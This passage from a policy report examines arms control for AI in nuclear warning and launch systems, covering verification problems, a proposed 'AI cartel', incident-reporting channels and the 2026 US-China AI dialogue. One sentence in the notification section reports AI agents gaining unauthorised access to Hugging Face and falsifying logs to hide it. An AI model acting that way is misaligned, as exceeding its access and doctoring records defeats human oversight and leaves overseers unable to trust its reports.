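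A rule that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons avoids the difficulty with ceilings, because the same rule can apply to a state with 60 warheads and one with 4,400. It would still be a greater burden on states with little warning time.

### Why inspectors would see too much

The American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the difficulty of checking limits on AI depends on how easily an inspector can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces.

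Inspection can work if a technology's military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart, or if the technology is confined to a few places. Warships look different from cargo ships, so outsiders can count them from a distance. Nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, but it sits in a few specialised plants, so an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI has neither advantage, because the same software can guide a delivery drone or an attack drone, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating could also learn a company's trade secrets or a military system's weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard-to-distinguish uses and widespread adoption the "dead zone" for arms control.

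They expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so it may look like a crewless cargo vessel. Drones that monitor crops could switch to reconnaissance with little more than a software change, perhaps within hours.

Limits on AI are especially hard to verify in nuclear warning systems. To confirm that a state did not rely on AI to detect missiles, inspectors would have to learn how its system combined signals and when it failed to notice a launch, which is the information an attacker would most want. A pledge to keep a human in charge of the launch is no easier to check. A state could show inspectors a drill in which an officer gives the order, then, after they leave, install software that accepts the order from a machine. Experts still disagree about how the Soviet Perimeter system worked, decades after it was built.

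### The proposal for an "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe would leave AI itself unrestricted and try to keep its military uses recognisable. They take encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Those choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though nobody had made them to help arms inspectors.

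They propose that a small group of leading states and companies make similar choices for AI on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe call the group a cartel because its members would set the rules and impose stricter ones on everybody else. Military systems might have to

- carry a digital watermark that identifies them as military
- run on distinctive chips or on networks separate from civilian ones
- record their reasoning in a form that people can check
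- undergo regular audits

A proposed cartel would supply advanced military AI only to states that followed its standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could enforce such rules by itself, since Chinese companies have built competitive models despite American chip controls. They also think a deal between two governments would not be enough, because too many countries and companies matter.

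Companies might have commercial reasons to join, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

The proposal depends on conditions that Vaynman and Volpe set out in a footnote. A state that cheats must gain only a small, brief advantage, the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and the rules must not expose company secrets. These conditions fail where premise 2 is true and an early lead lasts, so the cartel would work best where states have the least reason to race.

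The proposed watermark identifies only the systems that a state chooses to mark. If an inspector finds an unmarked drone program, it may be civilian or evidence of cheating. Audits could help, but they require some of the access that Vaynman and Volpe say states will refuse. Separate hardware is more promising, because an inspector can look at a chip or a cable without reading the software.

American policy is also moving the other way. The Pentagon is rushing to field commercial models, which makes military and civilian AI more alike. Pakistan and North Korea, the states that may find automation most tempting, are not among the leaders in AI, so others would have to persuade them. A threat to withhold the best systems would lose much of its force if they could download a good enough model for free. Rules that made military AI recognisable might make a race easier to watch without slowing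 it.

### Measures that need less trust

Some agreements concern behaviour that the other side can observe for itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. A similar agreement for autonomous systems could set distances that uncrewed vessels must keep from other ships, a signal to show that nobody is aboard, and a telephone number to call after a collision. Radar and cameras would reveal most violations, so nobody would need to inspect the software. Johnson's fictional war begins with this kind of collision. A state could still ram a ship on purpose and blame a malfunction, but the agreement would make it harder for that state to use the same excuse again.

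Notification is more ambitious, because a government has to believe what its rival reports. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion by a rival's AI is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. The rival reports 90 per cent of its accidents, but passes off 30 per cent of its attacks as accidents. A report then lowers the chance that the intrusion was an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. Without a report, the chance rises to 88 per cent. A channel for reporting accidents makes silence more alarming, which is dangerous if the rival does not know what its own system has done. The AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

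States can also share methods for testing AI. A nuclear-armed state benefits when a rival's warning system raises fewer false alarms, because a false alarm could lead the rival to launch missiles at it. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, warns that sharing technology can reduce suspicion but also improve a rival's ability to attack. Sharing test methods carries less of this risk than sharing the systems themselves, though tests based on real sensor data would reveal what those sensors can detect.

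Kimball proposes that armed forces report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits, which would again face the objections to inspection. He also suggests automated "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A state could install these without waiting for others. It could also act alone on Shanahan's advice to require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options.

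Making second-strike forces more secure requires the least trust, because it reduces a state's own need for risky automation. If better shelters and communications halved the insecure state's risk of being unable to retaliate, the rate of mistaken launches it could accept from AI would also halve, from the earlier figure of 1 in 400 crises to 1 in 800. Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove much of the demand for faster warning.

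Some protective measures alarm neighbours more than others. Several hundred new missile silos look like preparation for an attack, while bunkers for leaders and reliable links to submarines threaten nobody. Rivals may also prefer an opponent to stay vulnerable. An American planner who wants to be able to destroy Chinese missiles in a war is unlikely to want them better protected, even if that would make Chinese leaders less likely to depend on untested software.

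### The US-China dialogue on AI

In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

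The missing details matter more than the difference in names. According to InfoCom's Greek report on the agreement, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expected that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

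Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik is Russian state media, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account of the speech and adds that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the exchange, scheduled for November, took place.

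The American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Arms Control Association's list of its main points does not include AI. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", endorsed reform of the United Nations and criticised the International Criminal Court. Kang reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. The mechanism is still only a proposal, but it would include Russia and could address a misread alert or a drifting drone more directly than the US-China channel.

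Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of making concessions. He still saw some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. But a dialogue mainly about advanced commercial AI has so far produced no rule for nuclear warning or decision support.

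### How far premise 5 holds

The explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions have not weakened in the way premise 5 predicts. Between 2022 and 2026, New START expired, China's arsenal grew and the Pentagon began to treat some safety checks as obstacles, but more nuclear-armed states promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use. Even the Trump administration, despite its haste, repeated that pledge. A government might keep making the promise after its practice had changed, but there is no public evidence that any state has given up human control of the launch decision because a rival was ahead in AI.

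The other route to premise 5 is more plausible. Leaders could come to depend on AI for warnings and advice while formally keeping the decision, and most pledges would not prevent this. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that national positions on human control remain unclear, even though the subject has become prominent in international talks. Because there is no common definition of control, a government could give AI a larger role without admitting, or perhaps noticing, that it had changed its policy.

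Having several nuclear rivals does more to prevent new limits than to weaken existing ones. A third power complicates warhead ceilings and adds disputes that can halt negotiations. But two states would have the same trouble inspecting each other's software, and the United States and China have yet to define an incident even in bilateral talks. A government does not need a treaty to keep untested AI out of its nuclear warning system, because this restraint protects it from its own false alarms whatever its rivals decide.
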